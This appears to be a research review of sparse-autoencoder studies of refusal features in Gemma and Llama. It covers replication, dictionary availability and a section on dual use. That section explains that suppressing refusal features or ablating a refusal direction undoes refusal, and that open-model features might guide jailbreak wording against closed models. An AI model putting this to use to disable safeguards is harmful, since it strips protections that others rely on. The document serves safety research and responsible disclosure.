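*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which also used ready-made dictionaries, provides the partial support for shared features. It studied a larger Gemma model, whose features are numbered differently and have different directions. It listed 1,000 features for each kind of refusal, which probably exaggerates the overlap between kinds.

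Yeo and colleagues and, later, Prakash and colleagues searched the same two models for features that control refusal. The second study isn't an independent replication, because five of the six authors are the same people, and it doesn't cite the first. The two teams also chose different layers for the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues used layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama, while Prakash and colleagues used layers 16 and 13.

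Both teams published their code, and Prakash et al. also released the index numbers of the features they found. Another researcher could quickly check whether the seven Gemma features are among the 2,538 in the later study. Some overlap is almost guaranteed because both teams started from features close to a refusal direction. It would be more useful to check whether the later team kept those seven at a higher rate than other candidates.

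Attempts to reuse a method on another model have had mixed results. The rule that O'Brien et al. used to pick features in Phi-3 Mini performed poorly when Prakash et al. tried it on Gemma and Llama. But Prakash et al. used only the first half of the method, which picks features active on several tokens, and left out the step that tests each feature by raising its strength. They also measured whether ablation removed refusal, while O'Brien et al. had mainly tried to increase refusal.

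A search on Gemma 2 2B needs only one graphics card, so cost does not explain the lack of replications. Researchers probably get more credit for a new method than for confirming someone else's features. Work outside refusal shows that replication is possible. Arditi and Chen used open Qwen and Llama models to reproduce OpenAI's finding of "misaligned persona" features, which came from a private model. They used dictionaries for seven layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could also use those dictionaries for a new search for refusal features, without relying on Llama Scope's base-model dictionaries.

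### Research follows the available dictionaries

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B appear in so many refusal studies largely because they have dictionaries for every layer. Both are small models from 2024, and Prakash et al. list larger models as untested. The first Gemma Scope included dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 2 27B, but Neuronpedia didn't add pages for their features until November 2025, more than a year later.

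Open dictionaries for newer models often come out later than the models themselves. Gemma 4 had no Gemma Scope dictionaries when DeLeeuw wanted to study it in April 2026, so he trained one himself in about 35 minutes on Colab. The dictionary reconstructed activations well, but he had only 22 prompts for the part of the training meant to separate hazardous from harmless biology, and that part stopped working before training ended. One person can now train a dictionary easily, but it is much harder to train one that captures the behaviour they want to study.

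By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed David Chanin's dictionaries for Gemma 4. Coverage of other new models is thinner. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced dictionaries for one middle layer each of Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. One layer is enough to steer a model or test a classifier, but not to run Yeo and colleagues' search, which needs every layer, or to trace how harm features in one layer affect refusal features in another.

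Attention has also moved to other tools. Most 2026 posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lead with methods other than sparse autoencoders. One of these, the natural language autoencoder, translates an activation into a short text, then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Lin and Chanin gave one of these models feature directions from Gemma 3 27B dictionaries instead of activations, and sometimes got sensible labels.

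If this method proves reliable, it could help with refusal features, whose current labels depend on whatever ordinary documents happen to activate them. But it can also produce made-up explanations. Lin and Chanin say they don't know why it works and ask others to test it properly.

Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a website for steering Llama 3 8B with features, but by February 2026 the company had deprecated the site's interface and its API. Experiments that depended on them are now difficult to repeat, whereas researchers can keep using files they have downloaded.

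It is unclear how much of this applies to closed models. Yeo et al. note that their refusal features peak on the chat tokens at the end of the prompt, much as Anthropic found in its own model. But even Gemma and Llama responded differently to the same type of jailbreak. A closed model may have a similar general arrangement, though outsiders have no good basis for predicting its details from Gemma's.

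### Does the same access help people remove refusal?

A search for the features behind refusal also produces a list of features to suppress. Google DeepMind encourages research on refusal in its overview of Gemma Scope, but that research can also help someone who wants a model that never refuses. Yeo et al. acknowledge in a section on societal risks that targeted changes to a few features can undo refusal. But they argue that Arditi and colleagues had already shown this with a single direction, and that developers need this knowledge to build models that are safe without refusing too much.

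This is a good reply for models with open weights. Someone who has downloaded Gemma can remove the refusal direction without a dictionary, or retrain the model to comply. The feature methods take more work and generally do no better. Versions of open models with refusal removed are also publicly available, and they can have legitimate uses. DeLeeuw used one to write explicit biology prompts for testing whether other models would refuse them.

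The reply applies less to models that a company hosts. An attacker could measure refusal features in an open model, look for wording that weakens them, and try it on a closed model. DeLeeuw raises a similar concern about his own audit, since its score could help someone adjust a prompt until the model no longer refuses. But attackers already have simpler guides, such as the model's responses or the refusal direction. None of these refusal studies shows that features lead to better jailbreak prompts against closed models. The added risk is probably small for now, but nobody seems to have measured it.

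Researchers have no common practice for handling the risk. DeLeeuw requires a signed declaration for access to his most sensitive prompts and chose a licence that forbids uses that violate human rights. He argues that, unlike the usual permissive licences, it gives a legal remedy against misuse. This may deter a company but is unlikely to stop an anonymous attacker. He also recommends that anyone who finds a feature whose suppression disables refusal should tell the model's developer before publishing. But Yeo et al. had published a method and code for finding such features a year earlier. Advance notice would also achieve less than it does for ordinary software, because Google can't fix copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded.

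Public access can also help test defences. In January 2026, Neuronpedia put online a version of Llama 70B with a defence from Anthropic that limits how far the model drifts from its usual assistant character. Chanin and colleagues invited visitors to try to break it and acknowledged that it could be broken. The defence uses a single direction instead of dictionary features, but a feature-based defence such as CC-Delta could be tested the same way. Visitors could adapt their attacks to the steered model, whereas Assogba and colleagues' main tests used twelve fixed attacks.
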